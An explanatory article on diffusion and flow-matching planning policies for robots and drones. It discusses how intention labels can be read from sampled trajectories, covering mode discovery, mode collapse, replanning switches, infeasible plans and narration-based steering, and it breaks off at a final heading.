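# Reading intentions from the trajectories of generative planning policies

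## What is a generative planning policy, and what is an intention label?

A generative planning policy is a learned controller that directs a robot, vehicle or software agent by sampling plans from a probability distribution. Engineers usually train it on recordings of people or older planners doing the task, so that it generates new plans that resemble the recordings. An intention label is a short statement of purpose, such as "heading for site A", that a person or program attaches to a plan or to the path the agent actually took. The plans are lists of coordinates or motor commands, and nobody can read a purpose directly from them. This is a problem for an operator who has a dozen drones in the air and wants to know what they are doing.

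Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The state s is the situation at one moment, such as a drone's position, speed and surroundings. An action a is what the agent does at that moment, for example a velocity command. A policy, written π(a | s) in *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is a run of states and actions in order, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T). The word can refer either to a sampled plan, which is a sequence of actions or positions that the policy has generated but the agent has not yet carried out, or to an executed trajectory, which is the path the agent followed.

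Suppose a search drone is flying through a damaged building and has a wall ahead, which it can pass on the left or the right. Beyond the wall are two sites worth searching, A and B. The drone can reach either site from either side, but its battery allows only one visit. How should we label its next plan, and what would make that label true?

Planners of this kind go back to 2022, when *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues) introduced Diffuser, which generates the states and actions of a whole plan together instead of predicting one step after another. A year later, *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) generated only the actions, given camera images, which made the method fast enough for real robot arms. Newer systems build on both, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers were using such policies for robot arms, driving, teams of agents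 and drones. For example, *SketchPlan* (Norelius, Feldman and Schwager, 2025) turns a hand-drawn line into a drone's flight path. It succeeded in all its real flights through low and medium clutter, but in only 40% of those through dense clutter it had not encountered before.

### How noise becomes a plan

Most of these policies are diffusion models, which many image generators also use. *Coordinated Diffusion* (2026) defines a diffusion policy as a distribution p_θ(**a** | s) over action sequences **a**, given the state s. In practice, the policy is a procedure for drawing samples from this distribution, which is never written out explicitly.

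Training starts with good plans and spoils them. In the drone planner of Valuev, Zhura and colleagues (2026), in *DroneDiffusion*, a plan x₀ is a list of 24 future positions and headings, a tenth of a second apart. The training program picks a noise level k and mixes the plan with random numbers ε:

x_k = √ᾱ_k · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε

The number ᾱ_k falls from nearly 1 (the plan is almost intact) to nearly 0 (almost nothing but noise remains). A neural network then receives the spoiled plan and has to estimate the noise. The training loss fits on one line:

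L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_k, k, c)‖²

Here ε is the noise the program added, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of it, where θ is the network's adjustable parameters. The network's inputs are the spoiled plan x_k, the noise level k and the context c, which in *DroneDiffusion* includes the camera image, a goal point, the current speed and a map of where the camera is unreliable. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared errors over all the numbers in the plan, and E is the average over many plans, noise levels and draws of noise.

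Generating a plan runs the other way. The program begins with pure noise, 24 random waypoints that form a scribble, and repeats one step until the noise level reaches zero:

x_{k−1} = (x_k − (1 − α_k)/√(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε_θ(x_k, k, c)) / √α_k + σ_k z

At each step, the policy estimates the noise in the plan, subtracts a small part of it, rescales the result, and adds a little fresh noise z of size σ_k, except at the final step, which adds none. Here α_k sets how much of the plan survives a single noising step, and ᾱ_k is the product of the α values up to k. Valuev and colleagues use 500 of these steps when they start from scratch. Chi and colleagues used only 10, which took about a tenth of a second on a consumer graphics card.

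A diffusion model trained with a squared error can still choose between left and right. A network trained with the same error to predict the plan directly would output the average of the recorded plans, and the average of "2 metres left" and "2 metres right" is the middle of the wall. Diffusion avoids this by taking the average repeatedly at falling noise levels. Suppose the plan is a single number, the sideways position at the wall, with half the recordings at −2 metres and half at +2, and the noisy value at some step is +0.3. When ᾱ is 0.01, the best estimate of the clean value is only +0.12, because under so much noise 0.3 is very weak evidence for either side. The same noisy value gives an estimate of +1.38 when ᾱ is 0.5, and +2.00 to two decimal places when ᾱ is 0.9. A small random lean early on therefore grows into a definite route past the wall, which is to the right here and would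 have been to the left if the value had been −0.3.

Flow matching reaches the same end by a simpler road. Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching*, describe the basic version. Draw a noise sample x⁰ and a recorded action or plan a, and join them by a straight line, so that the point at time t between 0 and 1 is xᵗ = (1 − t)x⁰ + t·a. The network learns a velocity v_φ, the direction in which to move from any such point, with the loss

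L = E ‖v_φ(t, o, xᵗ) − (a − x⁰)‖²

where o is the agent's observation and φ are the parameters. To generate a plan, the program draws noise once and follows the velocity from t = 0 to t = 1. It adds no further noise on the way, so the same noise and the same observation always give the same plan, and all the variety comes from the starting draw. The contrast with diffusion is less sharp than it sounds, because a common fast sampler for diffusion models can also drop the noise between steps. Speed is the usual reason for preferring flow matching. Lee and colleagues compressed their flow model into policies that need a single step, and these ran about 14.5 times faster than diffusion-based methods on a set of team-combat benchmarks.

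### Why one situation gives several plans

The policy generates each plan starting from random numbers, so it can produce different plans in the same state. Chi and colleagues show this with a robot that must push a T-shaped block to a target and can go round the block on either side. Their policy approached from the left or the right with equal probability and then kept to that side for the whole run. Two older methods favoured one side, and a third failed to commit to either. The trajectories round each side form a mode, a group of similar trajectories to which the policy gives substantial probability.

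Modes don't necessarily correspond to goals. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, point out that distinct behaviours may come from different goals or from different feasible routes to the same goal. The search drone has both kinds of variety because it can go left or right to either A or B. An observer who sees it swing left learns its route but may learn nothing about its destination.

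The policy also samples a new plan long before the current one runs out. Janner and colleagues had the agent carry out only the first action of each plan. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight steps before replanning worked best for most of their tasks. If the robot replans after very few steps, it can jitter because consecutive actions come from different modes, but if it waits too long, it reacts too slowly to changes in the world. Valuev and colleagues' drone planner takes about 0.18 seconds to produce a plan covering 2.4 seconds of flight, so it could replace each plan after less than a tenth of that plan has been flown. To get that speed, they start from the previous plan and refine it in 11 steps, and they can hold its first few waypoints fixed so that the new plan agrees with the old.

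The drone may never fly most of a sampled plan, so a label on that plan may not describe what the drone goes on to do. While the drone is far from the wall, the next sampled plan can pass on the right instead of the left. Once the drone is well to the left of the wall, its position makes further left-hand plans likely, and the label "passing left" becomes fairly reliable.

### From a trajectory to a label

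An intention label is a readable goal that a procedure, called the labeller, assigns to a trajectory. If g is the labeller and τ is a trajectory, g(τ) might be "heading for site A". The survey by Xu and colleagues proposes, as a direction for research, labelling drone trajectories in search and rescue, where operators must understand why a swarm spreads out as it does. One of its sample labels is "Agent A secures exit route". The survey gives no method for computing the labels and does not test them.

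The definition doesn't specify the list of goals or the labeller's input, so whoever builds the labeller has to choose both. If the list contains only A and B, a drone that is returning to charge will still be labelled A or B. The input could be one sampled plan, a batch of them, or the path flown so far. A single plan may be too short. The guided plans in *DroneDiffusion* averaged about 3.4 metres, enough to show which side of a wall the drone will take but not which of two distant rooms it will end up in. The planner in that system receives a goal point as input, so one could read the immediate destination from that point instead of the trajectory, but the problem is harder when a policy isn't given a goal.

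The word "intention" gives little help, because authors use it for quite different things. In *AID*, Lew, Cao and colleagues (2025) study teams of agents that gather information, and they use "intent" to mean a bell-shaped probability distribution over an agent's planned future positions. This helps teammates avoid covering the same ground, but it doesn't include a goal. A single bell curve fitted to plans on both sides of the wall would have its centre in the wall. In the drone survey *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence*, by Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), the intent belongs to the human who gives the instructions. In *Unveiling Decision Intention for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) write that intention is "not used as a technical term". They mean information that helps people understand an agent's future decisions, and they display it as a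 later state that is very important for the task.

Stricter definitions of intention fit generative policies badly. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) treats an intention as a set of states that the agent has committed to reaching. For an agent with perfect knowledge and an optimal implementation, the set counts as an intention only if the policy reaches it from every state with the highest achievable probability. Suppose a drone samples site A half the time and site B the other half. It reaches A with a probability of at most one half, and a policy that always flew to A would do better, so A is not its intention. By the same argument, neither is B. The set "A or B" may well pass the test, but that label, though correct, would not help the operator predict which site the drone will fly to.

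### What a label claims

The label "heading for site A" can stand for three different claims, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

On the descriptive reading, an intention label describes the trajectory, for instance as bending left round the wall and ending closer to A than to B. Anyone with the coordinates can check this description, given an agreed rule for what counts as heading toward A.

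The predictive reading is that the drone will arrive at A. This prediction can fail even if the plan points straight at A, because the policy may sample again or a door may turn out to be shut. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers similar methods, which explain an action by the states it is likely to lead to, for example by the probability of reaching a goal within eight steps. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) defines an intention as the probability that the agent will fulfil a given goal from its present state. A person guesses a goal the agent might have, and the method estimates the probability from recorded behaviour alone. In one state of a cooking game, an agent's intention to serve soup was 0.82. The user also sets a threshold below which no label applies. If 60% of recorded flights from the drone's present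 state ended at A, a threshold of 0.5 would give the label A and a threshold of 0.8 would give none.

The causal reading is the most demanding. It requires that something about site A, as the policy processes it, produced this path. Recorded flights can't establish this, however many there are, because a drone with a habit of turning left would fly the same way if A happened to lie on the left. We also need to know what would have happened under other conditions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a formal test. A recommender system that shows addictive content intends the user to keep watching if some other policy would have served the system just as well had the user been certain to watch anyway. Similarly, the drone intends A to be searched if flying elsewhere would be just as good were another drone certain to search A. The definition needs a model of the agent's beliefs and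 a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is for the agent. A policy trained only to imitate recordings has no explicit utility function, so somebody would have to supply one.

An intention label can be judged as an explanation by its faithfulness and its plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the behaviour. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the operator's screen shows a warm spot at site A, and the label reads "heading for site A to check the heat source". The operator will probably believe it. But if the drone turned left because most of the training flights turned left at walls, the label is plausible but unfaithful, even if the drone goes on to reach A. With a generative policy, a faithful explanation can also be implausible. When left and right are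 equally good, the starting noise, rather than anything in the building, determines which side the drone takes, and few operators would accept that as a reason.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use a similar pair of concepts, reliability and interpretability, and argue that the two tend to conflict. A detailed breakdown of a model's code would be the most reliable explanation, while a simplified, possibly misleading summary would be the most interpretable. In their own method, however, reliability measures how often the agent does what the label led people to expect. This falls short of faithfulness because a labeller can match the agent's behaviour without access to the policy's inner workings. They also warn that people readily read purposes into machines, and that a few observed runs are weak evidence of purpose.

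## Do sampled trajectories fall into distinct groups that can be named?

"Passing left" is a useful label if the drone's left-hand plans resemble one another, differ clearly from its right-hand plans, and recur. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) define such groups precisely in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. In a state s, the recorded actions fall into K(s) sets, with a gap Δ(s) > 0 between any two. If K(s) is 1, the behaviour has a single mode. For the search drone at the wall, K(s) is at least 2, because no good plan goes through the middle.

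With a trained policy, nobody has the list of sets. Somebody has to find them, and it isn't certain that they exist.

### Finding groups without names

Behavioral Mode Discovery, the method of Longhini and colleagues, searches a trained policy for its modes without any labels. The policy computes an action from the state s and some random noise w, so whoever controls the noise controls the behaviour to some extent. But the policy draws new noise at every step, and a mode such as "go to the northern goal" lasts for a whole run. The method therefore adds a code z, a whole number such as 0, 1, 2 or 3, and trains two small networks around the policy, which stays frozen:

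1. The program draws a code z at random and keeps it fixed for the run.
2. At each step a steering policy π_ψ(w | s, z) picks the noise, the frozen policy turns that noise into an action, and the simulator moves the robot.
3. A classifier q_φ(z | s) receives the state that the robot has reached and estimates which code is in force.
4. The steering policy earns a reward of log q_φ(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that code. The classifier trains on the same runs.

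The steering policy earns most when each code leads the robot to places where the other codes don't. Averaged over many runs, the reward is a lower bound on a standard quantity, the mutual information between codes and states:

I(Z; S) ≥ E[log q_φ(z | s) − log p(z)]

Mutual information measures how much one learns about the code by seeing the state. It is zero if every code produces the same states. With K equally likely codes, its maximum is ln K, which requires that the code can always be identified from the state. Longhini and colleagues use states instead of actions because different actions can have the same result, for instance when a robot arm bends its joints differently but moves its hand along the same line.

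To check that this number tracks the number of modes, they trained three policies to move a point from the centre of a two-dimensional world to a goal. The demonstrations covered one, two and four goals, and the method always had four codes available. The estimates were 0.00, 0.58 and 1.06 respectively.

If the runs differ only in their goal, the information can be at most 0 for one goal, ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for two and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for four. The method recovered about 84% of this maximum with two goals and 76% with four. Some shortfall is unavoidable, since all runs start at the same point and the first states reveal little about the code. The estimates put the three policies in the right order, but they don't show how many groups there are. About 2.9 perfectly distinct groups would also give the four-goal estimate of 1.06, so an observer with only that number couldn't tell three clear groups from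 four blurred ones.

The number of codes is also a choice. In a harder version of the same world, four codes recovered only three of the four goals, because the classifier sometimes split runs to the same goal into separate modes based on small differences. Eight codes recovered all four goals with one method of retraining the policy, but only 2.3 on average with another.

### Where the names come from

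The code z is a number, and nothing in the method connects code 2 with a description such as "northern goal". A code's meaning also doesn't carry over from one training run to the next. Longhini and colleagues trained the steering policy three times for a four-legged robot with four possible destinations. Two of the runs grouped the robot's behaviour identically, but no code led to the same destination in both. In the third run, two codes led to the same destination, and the robot went to only three of the four. An operator's display that showed "mode 2" would therefore need a new key after every retraining. Longhini and colleagues leave attaching language to the codes to later work. To score their own experiments, they used hand-written rules that assigned each trajectory to a known mode.

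*INTENT* (Tang and Ma, 2025) instead starts with four named intentions: straight, left, right and static. The system predicts where pedestrians and vehicles will move next. During training, a fixed rule assigns one of the four names to each observed track whose shape is easy to recognise. Contrastive learning then trains a network to place examples of the same class close together and examples of different classes far apart. This helps with the many tracks that fit no class neatly, such as that of a pedestrian who seems to be both walking straight on and turning left.

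These four labels are easy to understand, but they name directions of movement rather than intentions. Tang and Ma give the example of a pedestrian who steps around a parked car to keep walking forward, and whose last few steps would mislead a predictor. The search drone would mislead a predictor in the same way when it swings left around the wall on its way to site B. A fixed list also can't reveal behaviours that nobody thought to include, which mode discovery is meant to find.

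A compromise is to cluster the sampled plans first and then name the clusters, for example by reducing 100 plans to six candidates and describing each one. The accuracy of the names then depends on the clusters. If a cluster mixes flights to A with flights to B because both begin by going left, the name "heading for A" will be wrong for some of its members.

### Modes that disappear during training

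After training a policy by imitation, engineers often fine-tune it with reinforcement learning to earn more reward. This can destroy the groups that a labeller was built to recognise. Longhini and colleagues measured this effect in the Avoid task, where a robot arm must move its tip past obstacles to a finish line and can take 24 distinct routes. They counted a route, or mode, as covered if the robot succeeded in at least 80% of its attempts at it. The table gives averages over three training runs. The last two columns show results for fine-tuning with the mutual-information reward added to the task reward.

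| Fine-tuning method | Success | Modes covered, of 24 | Success with added reward | Modes covered with added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 94% | 20 | – | – |
| Small corrections to the policy's actions | 98% | 1 | 99% | 7.3 |
| Learned choice of noise | 100% | 2 | 100% | 10 |
| Retraining the policy network itself | 100% | 6.3 | 94% | 9.7 |

A variant of the last method that retrained more of the denoising steps kept a single mode. Longhini and colleagues think this is probably because the routes differ in length, which favours the shorter ones.

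An engineer who watched only the success rate would see it rise from 94% to 100% and would miss the loss of up to 19 of the 20 routes. A labeller built before fine-tuning would still have names for all 20. If only one route remains, the policy's choice is easy to predict, but the operator learns nothing new from the label.

The added reward is λ(log q_φ(z | s) − log p(z)), where λ sets its weight relative to the task reward. It keeps the codes distinguishable while the policy changes, and in Avoid it preserved between a third and a half of the original modes. It didn't always help. In a task where the robot can lift a peg from either end, retraining the policy network still left only one of the two ways, whereas small corrections kept both at 99% success. In a simulated kitchen with 24 possible orders of work, the method covered an average of 2.3 orders, compared with one for most alternatives,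 but the overall success rate fell from 99% to 82%.

### How multimodal are these policies?

Mode discovery assumes that the trained policy has several modes, but work since Chi and colleagues' diffusion policy has found that this is often false. Their policy for pushing a T-shaped block went round either side with equal probability, which made having several modes seem a natural property of diffusion.

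*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) makes the sceptical case. It compared generative policies with plain regression, which outputs one fixed action for each observation, on 28 common benchmarks using the same network architectures. The generative policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision.

They then looked for modes in situations chosen to be ambiguous. With the T-shaped block exactly on its axis of symmetry, every sampled plan went to the same side. In a kitchen where the robot could begin with any of several jobs, the samples formed a single cluster. They also replaced each sampled action with the average of 64 samples. This would have driven the robot into the block if half the samples had gone left and half right, but success fell only from 97% to 95% on the block task, from 99% to 97% in the kitchen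 and from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task.

The kitchen result matters most for labels. Over 1,000 runs, the regression policy completed the jobs in about as many different orders as the generative one, although it uses no randomness. Its variety must have come from differences in what the robot observed. Similarly, a drone that flies to A on some days and B on others may seem to be choosing between them, when small differences in the camera image determine where it goes each time.

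Pan and colleagues think the data are too sparse. Observations have many dimensions, so two recordings rarely show different actions in nearly the same situation. The policy can then memorise one action for each observation and switch rapidly between actions as the observation changes. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues tested this idea in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) by recording several actions for each observation in an artificial task. The more actions they recorded per observation, the better the trained policy matched the demonstrator's spread of behaviour, including its separate modes.

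Datres and colleagues examined the recordings instead of the policies. For similar situations in each dataset, they clustered the actions that followed and estimated the number of modes over the next 30 steps. The estimate was 1.01 modes for the block-pushing data and 1.23 for the kitchen data. Most of the standard benchmarks contain hardly any multimodal behaviour for a policy to learn, which supports Pan and colleagues' findings but limits what those findings prove.

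When Datres and colleagues recorded a surgical robot grasping tissue in two different ways, the estimate rose to 2.27. On that task, regression averaged the two grasps and never succeeded, while another policy that had collapsed to one grasp still succeeded 85% of the time. A policy therefore has to avoid mixing the modes but doesn't have to reproduce all of them, so engineers may not notice, or mind, that one is missing.

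Scarce data can't be the whole explanation. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ten policies on balanced recordings of the block task, pairing every demonstration with its mirror image in each training batch. The policies differed only in their random seed. Eight of the ten went the same way round in all 50 runs. On average, 97.6% of a policy's runs went the same way, and that direction depended on the seed.

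The trained networks favour one direction because of what they learn, not because of the diffusion formulas. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained network with the exact mathematical solution for the same recordings, the solution produced both directions in roughly equal numbers. From 256 starting noises, it generated plans close to 174 different recorded ones, while the trained networks came close to only 2.6 on average. A network must learn precisely how to separate the two directions as the noise falls, but in practice it learns this too weakly, so a small accidental bias towards one side decides the direction every time.

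Their remedy is to match each recorded plan in a training batch to a nearby noise sample, instead of pairing them at random, so that different regions of noise correspond to different modes. This raised the share of the rarer direction from 2.4% to 35%. On two tasks with a real humanoid robot, the split between left and right hand went from 100:0 to 50:50, but success fell from 75% to 60% on one and from 100% to 90% on the other. Some of the recovered modes worked badly, including one in an object-rotation task that succeeded only 40% of the time.

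There is also evidence on the other side. Longhini and colleagues' policy in the flat world reached all four goals. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a diffusion policy by reinforcement learning in a world with symmetric goals, and the policy's actions consistently had more than one mode at the points midway between the goals. Both worlds are small, and training visits their ambiguous states repeatedly.

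A diffusion policy therefore does not always produce distinct kinds of plan from the same state, and each policy needs its own test. One can hold the state fixed, draw many plans with different noise, and see whether they form clusters. Fifty plans may be too few, since a mode with a 2% share will be absent from them about 36% of the time. Recordings of past flights cannot replace this test, because the situation varies in them along with the noise. If a policy has collapsed to one mode, a label such as "passing left because the left is clearer" may explain nothing, since another training seed could have produced a drone that always passes on the right.

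### Switching from one group to another

A policy that has kept several modes creates a different problem for labels, because it can change mode every time it replans. *SEAM* (2026) attributes this to the independent noise used to generate each plan. The unexecuted part of the old plan overlaps in time with the start of the new one, and ideally the two would agree. But one plan may have the robot grasp an object from above and the next from the side, even though the camera image has barely changed.

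If a drone makes 5.5 plans a second and each is equally likely to go left or right, consecutive plans will disagree half the time. A label computed from the latest plan will then flip two or three times a second, even though the drone's purpose hasn't changed. *IMLE Policy* (2025) argues that this problem is inherent in any model that captures several modes accurately, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that representing several strategies doesn't stop a robot from switching between them midway.

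Several remedies tie the new plan to the old one:

- *IMLE Policy* generates a batch of plans and keeps the one closest to the previous plan over the stretch they share. From time to time it drops this rule, so that the robot doesn't stay with a poor plan.
- *WarmPrior* (2026) draws the starting noise from around the previous actions. A narrow spread holds the robot to its current mode, and a wide one brings the alternatives back.
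- *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) also keeps the starting noise related from one plan to the next.
- *IntentVLA* (2026) gives the policy recent camera images as well as the current one. This reduced the disagreement between overlapping plans on all 12 of its tasks. Its measure is the distance between the planned actions, however, so it can't separate a change of mode from a slight wobble.

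Behavioral Mode Discovery has a remedy built in, because its code stays fixed for the whole run.

These methods make a label steadier and a better prediction, since a drone held to the left will probably pass on the left. But the steadiness comes from the added rule, and the policy itself may still give both sides equal probability. An operator who sees a constant "passing left" won't learn that the drone could as easily have gone right. A labeller could show this by classifying a batch of fresh samples as well as the plan in use. If 52 out of 100 go left and 48 go right, "undecided" describes the policy better than either direction.

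### Plans that cannot be carried out

Some samples belong to no useful group because the robot can't execute them. Datres and colleagues explain why having several modes makes such samples hard to avoid. For a policy whose only randomness is the starting noise, as in flow matching, they prove a limit on the number of modes N that can each have more than a given probability:

N ≤ 1 + C · L/Δ

Here Δ is the gap between modes, L is the most the plan can change per unit change in the noise, and C depends only on the chosen probability. A policy with a small L can't give much probability to many widely separated modes.

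Suppose some noise values lead to plans that pass the wall on the left and others to plans that pass it on the right. The noise values form one continuous cloud, so if the plan changes continuously with the noise, some values in between must produce plans that run into the wall. Making the plan change more sharply with the noise narrows this strip of bad values but can't remove it. In two of Datres and colleagues' navigation tasks, the strip was negligible and the policy succeeded at least 99% of the time. In two harder tasks with 16 routes each, the policy covered all or nearly all of the routes, but about half of the noise values between one route and another gave invalid paths, and success was 47% and 41%.

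Plans through walls were already a known fault of Diffuser, the planner from 2022. Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, devised a way to detect them without a map. Their program adds noise to a finished plan, lets the diffusion model remove it again, and measures how far the restored plan is from the original:

restoration gap(τ) = E ‖τ − restore(τ + σε)‖

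Here ε is random noise and σ its size. The model can usually rebuild a feasible plan because it has learned from many similar pieces. A plan that crosses a wall resembles nothing in the training data, so the restored version tends to differ from the original. In maze tests, the gap between the original and restored versions was larger for plans through walls than for normal ones, and the program can reject any plan whose gap exceeds a threshold. The test measures how familiar a plan is to the model, so it might also reject a sound but unusual plan.

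The fault persists in recent systems. Valuev and colleagues checked their drone planner's paths against a precise 3-D scan of the test arena and found that 14.7% of the network's unguided paths collided with something. Guidance that pushes each path away from obstacles during sampling cut this to 7.8%, but increased the average distance between the path's end and the requested point from 0.61 to 0.72 metres.

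The label "heading for site A" can accurately describe a plan that goes through a wall, but it is useless as a prediction because the plan can't be carried out. A labeller should check that a plan is feasible before naming it, and should exclude infeasible plans when counting the samples that support each label. Otherwise, many impossible routes to A could give that label more support than a few flyable routes give B.

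The opposite error is to discard rare plans that would work. In *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies*, Yu, Sanokowski and Khadiv (2026) point out that a policy trained on few demonstrations mostly repeats its dominant modes, while methods that increase its variety often produce motions the robot can't perform. Their system searches for plans that are unusual but still close to what the policy has learned, repairs them in simulation, and retrains the policy on those that succeed. In a kitchen task, it found successful sequences of jobs that the original policy rarely produced. Each round of retraining can therefore add behaviours that the labeller has no name for.

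## How can a sampled plan be described in words?

Coordinates alone contain no information about objects such as cups or doors, so a program that describes a plan in words must first predict what would happen if the robot carried it out. *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian et al., 2025) presents such a program, FOREWARN, for a robot arm. It groups the policy's samples, predicts the outcome of each group, describes each outcome in a sentence, and uses the sentences to pick the plan that best fits the user's request. Choosing among a policy's samples without retraining the policy is a form of steering.

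One of their tasks shows why a robot might need this. The policy had learned two good ways of picking up a cup, by the handle or by the rim with a finger inside. If the cup holds water for a guest, only the handle grasp is acceptable. But the policy receives only camera images and the position of the robot's hand and gripper, not the request, so it samples both kinds of grasp.

### From a hundred samples to six sentences

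The policy is a diffusion policy, trained on 100 demonstrations per task. Each decision then takes five steps:

1. The policy samples 100 plans, each a run of 64 hand positions and gripper settings.
2. A clustering program sorts them into six groups and passes on the average plan of each group.
3. A world model, which is a learned simulator, predicts what each of the six plans would lead to.
4. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) turns each prediction into a sentence, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".
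5. The same model receives the user's request and the six sentences as a multiple-choice question, and the robot carries out the plan it picks.

The paper's appendix describes the averaging in the second step, but the main text names a different clustering method. If the program does average, the robot may carry out a plan that the policy never sampled. This could bring back the problem of the drone that averages left and right and hits the wall. However, the world model predicts the outcome of the averaged plan itself, so if that plan would turn out badly, the description should at least reflect that.

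The world model, DreamerV3, compresses the camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state z, and learns how each action changes z. For each task, Wu and colleagues trained it on 100 demonstrations and 250 of the policy's own runs, minus 50 of these recordings that they kept for testing. The policy's runs included failures, and the model would probably not have learned to predict a dropped cup without them.

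The obvious next step would be to turn the predicted states back into pictures and show them to the vision-language model. Wu and colleagues skip the pictures. They take an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, remove the part that processes images, and put the world model in its place. A single added layer converts 16 of the predicted latent states into the same form as the model's words. They then fine-tune about 0.27% of the parameters on narrations that they wrote by hand for the recordings. The whole procedure chooses

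a* = the plan aⁱ, for i = 1 to 6, with the highest R(T(zⁱ); ℓ)

where zⁱ is the predicted outcome of plan aⁱ, T is the narration step, ℓ is the user's request, and R is how well the narration fits the request. The model never outputs R as a number. It only names the best option.

### How accurate are the narrations?

Wu and colleagues compared FOREWARN's narrations with their own narrations of held-out recordings from two tasks, picking up a cup and picking up a bag of chips. They also tried four other inputs. The table shows the share of narrations that matched.

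| What the narrator received | Cup | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted latent states (FOREWARN) | 87% | 75% | 82% |
| Latent states computed from what really happened | 92% | 77% | 85% |
| The current image and the raw actions | 37% | 36% | 37% |
| Predicted images, shown to GPT-4o | 36% | 33% | 35% |
| Real images, shown to GPT-4o | 61% | 43% | 52% |

The cup narrations describe a grasp by the handle, a grasp by the rim, or a failed grasp. If these three outcomes were equally common, guessing would be right a third of the time, and the model that received raw actions did little better. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned that model on the same sentences as FOREWARN, but with a lower learning rate and coarser 4-bit weights, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the input. The result still makes sense, because whether a hand position counts as "by the handle" depends on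 where the handle is and what happens on contact.

The gap between 82% and 35% is harder to interpret because the two models differ in both input and training. FOREWARN's narrator works from latent states and was trained on hand-written examples, while GPT-4o works from pictures and had no such training. GPT-4o got about half the narrations wrong even with pictures of what really happened, so poor prediction can't be the only cause of its errors. GPT-4o is also an old model by now.

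The true answers came from hand annotation, and Wu and colleagues themselves judged whether each narration matched. They also had GPT-4o rate the similarity of each pair of sentences from 0 to 1. FOREWARN scored 0.76, compared with 0.81 for the version that received what really happened. The model given raw actions scored 0.51, and the one shown predicted images scored 0.58. The gap is probably smaller on this measure because sentences such as "grasps the cup by the handle" and "grasps the cup by the rim" share most of their words.

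The narrator seems to contribute about as much to the remaining failures as the world model does. Wu and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the world model, but their results support this only weakly. When they checked the components separately, on 20 runs per task, the world model was right 78% of the time and the narrator 80%. Replacing the predicted future with the real one improved the narrations by only three points.

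The same check shows that a system can judge plans well but describe them badly. The model given raw actions narrated only 35% of the runs correctly, but it was right 63% of the time when judging whether each plan was good or bad for the task. Someone who reads the narrations therefore needs direct evidence that they are accurate, not just a high success rate for the robot.

### Steering by narration

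Wu and colleagues then used the narrations to choose the plan, and added a third task, putting a fork in a bowl. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the task the way the user wanted. For the original requests, the cup had to be fit to serve to a guest, the bag had to be held with as little contact as possible, and the fork had to stay clean enough to eat with.

They also changed the requests without retraining anything. In the new versions, the cup's handle was oily, the bag had to be held as securely as possible, and the gripper had to touch as much of the fork as possible. For the cup and the bag, this made the previously worse grasp the better one.

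| Method | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, new request | Bag, new request | Fork, new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Same world model and language model, no narration | 80% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Same world model, success classifier | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Narrations from raw actions | 40% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% |

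According to the paper, each figure comes from 20 trials, but its margins of error (±14 points on a rate of 30%) are what one would expect from ten. The effect is large either way. With the original requests, steering raised the total from 12 to 44 successes in 60 trials.

The unsteered policy did better on the new requests than on the old ones, even though it receives neither. The cup results suggest that it took the handle in roughly 30% of runs, took the rim in about half, and failed in the rest. So in this task, steering mostly corrected good grasps that didn't match the request, rather than clumsy ones.

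The third and fourth methods in the table leave out the text step. In one, the language model receives the predicted latent states and directly outputs the index numbers of the good plans. In the other, a small classifier labels each predicted outcome a success or a failure. With the original requests, the classifier matches FOREWARN exactly, so describing the outcomes in words gave no benefit there. With the new requests, both methods perform far worse. The classifier learned that a grasp by the handle is good, and it has no input for information about the oil.

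The language model without narrations received the new request, but its success on the cup task still fell from 80% to 30%. Its fine-tuning had paired each task with a single request, so it could score well in training without using the request. The narrator learns only to describe what will happen. Its description goes to a model that judges whether the outcome is desirable and has already learned from ordinary text that oily handles are slippery. A direct method trained on many different requests might well perform as well, but Wu and colleagues didn't test one. They found that narration lets the robot follow new requests after training on only a few hundred recordings.

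Accurate narrations matter too. The last method in the table has the text step and the same choosing procedure, but its narrations are mostly wrong. It does about as well as no steering.

Later work divides the work in the same way. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), for example, leaves several generalist robot policies unchanged and uses a visual verifier to choose among the actions they generate.

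### What does the narration cause?

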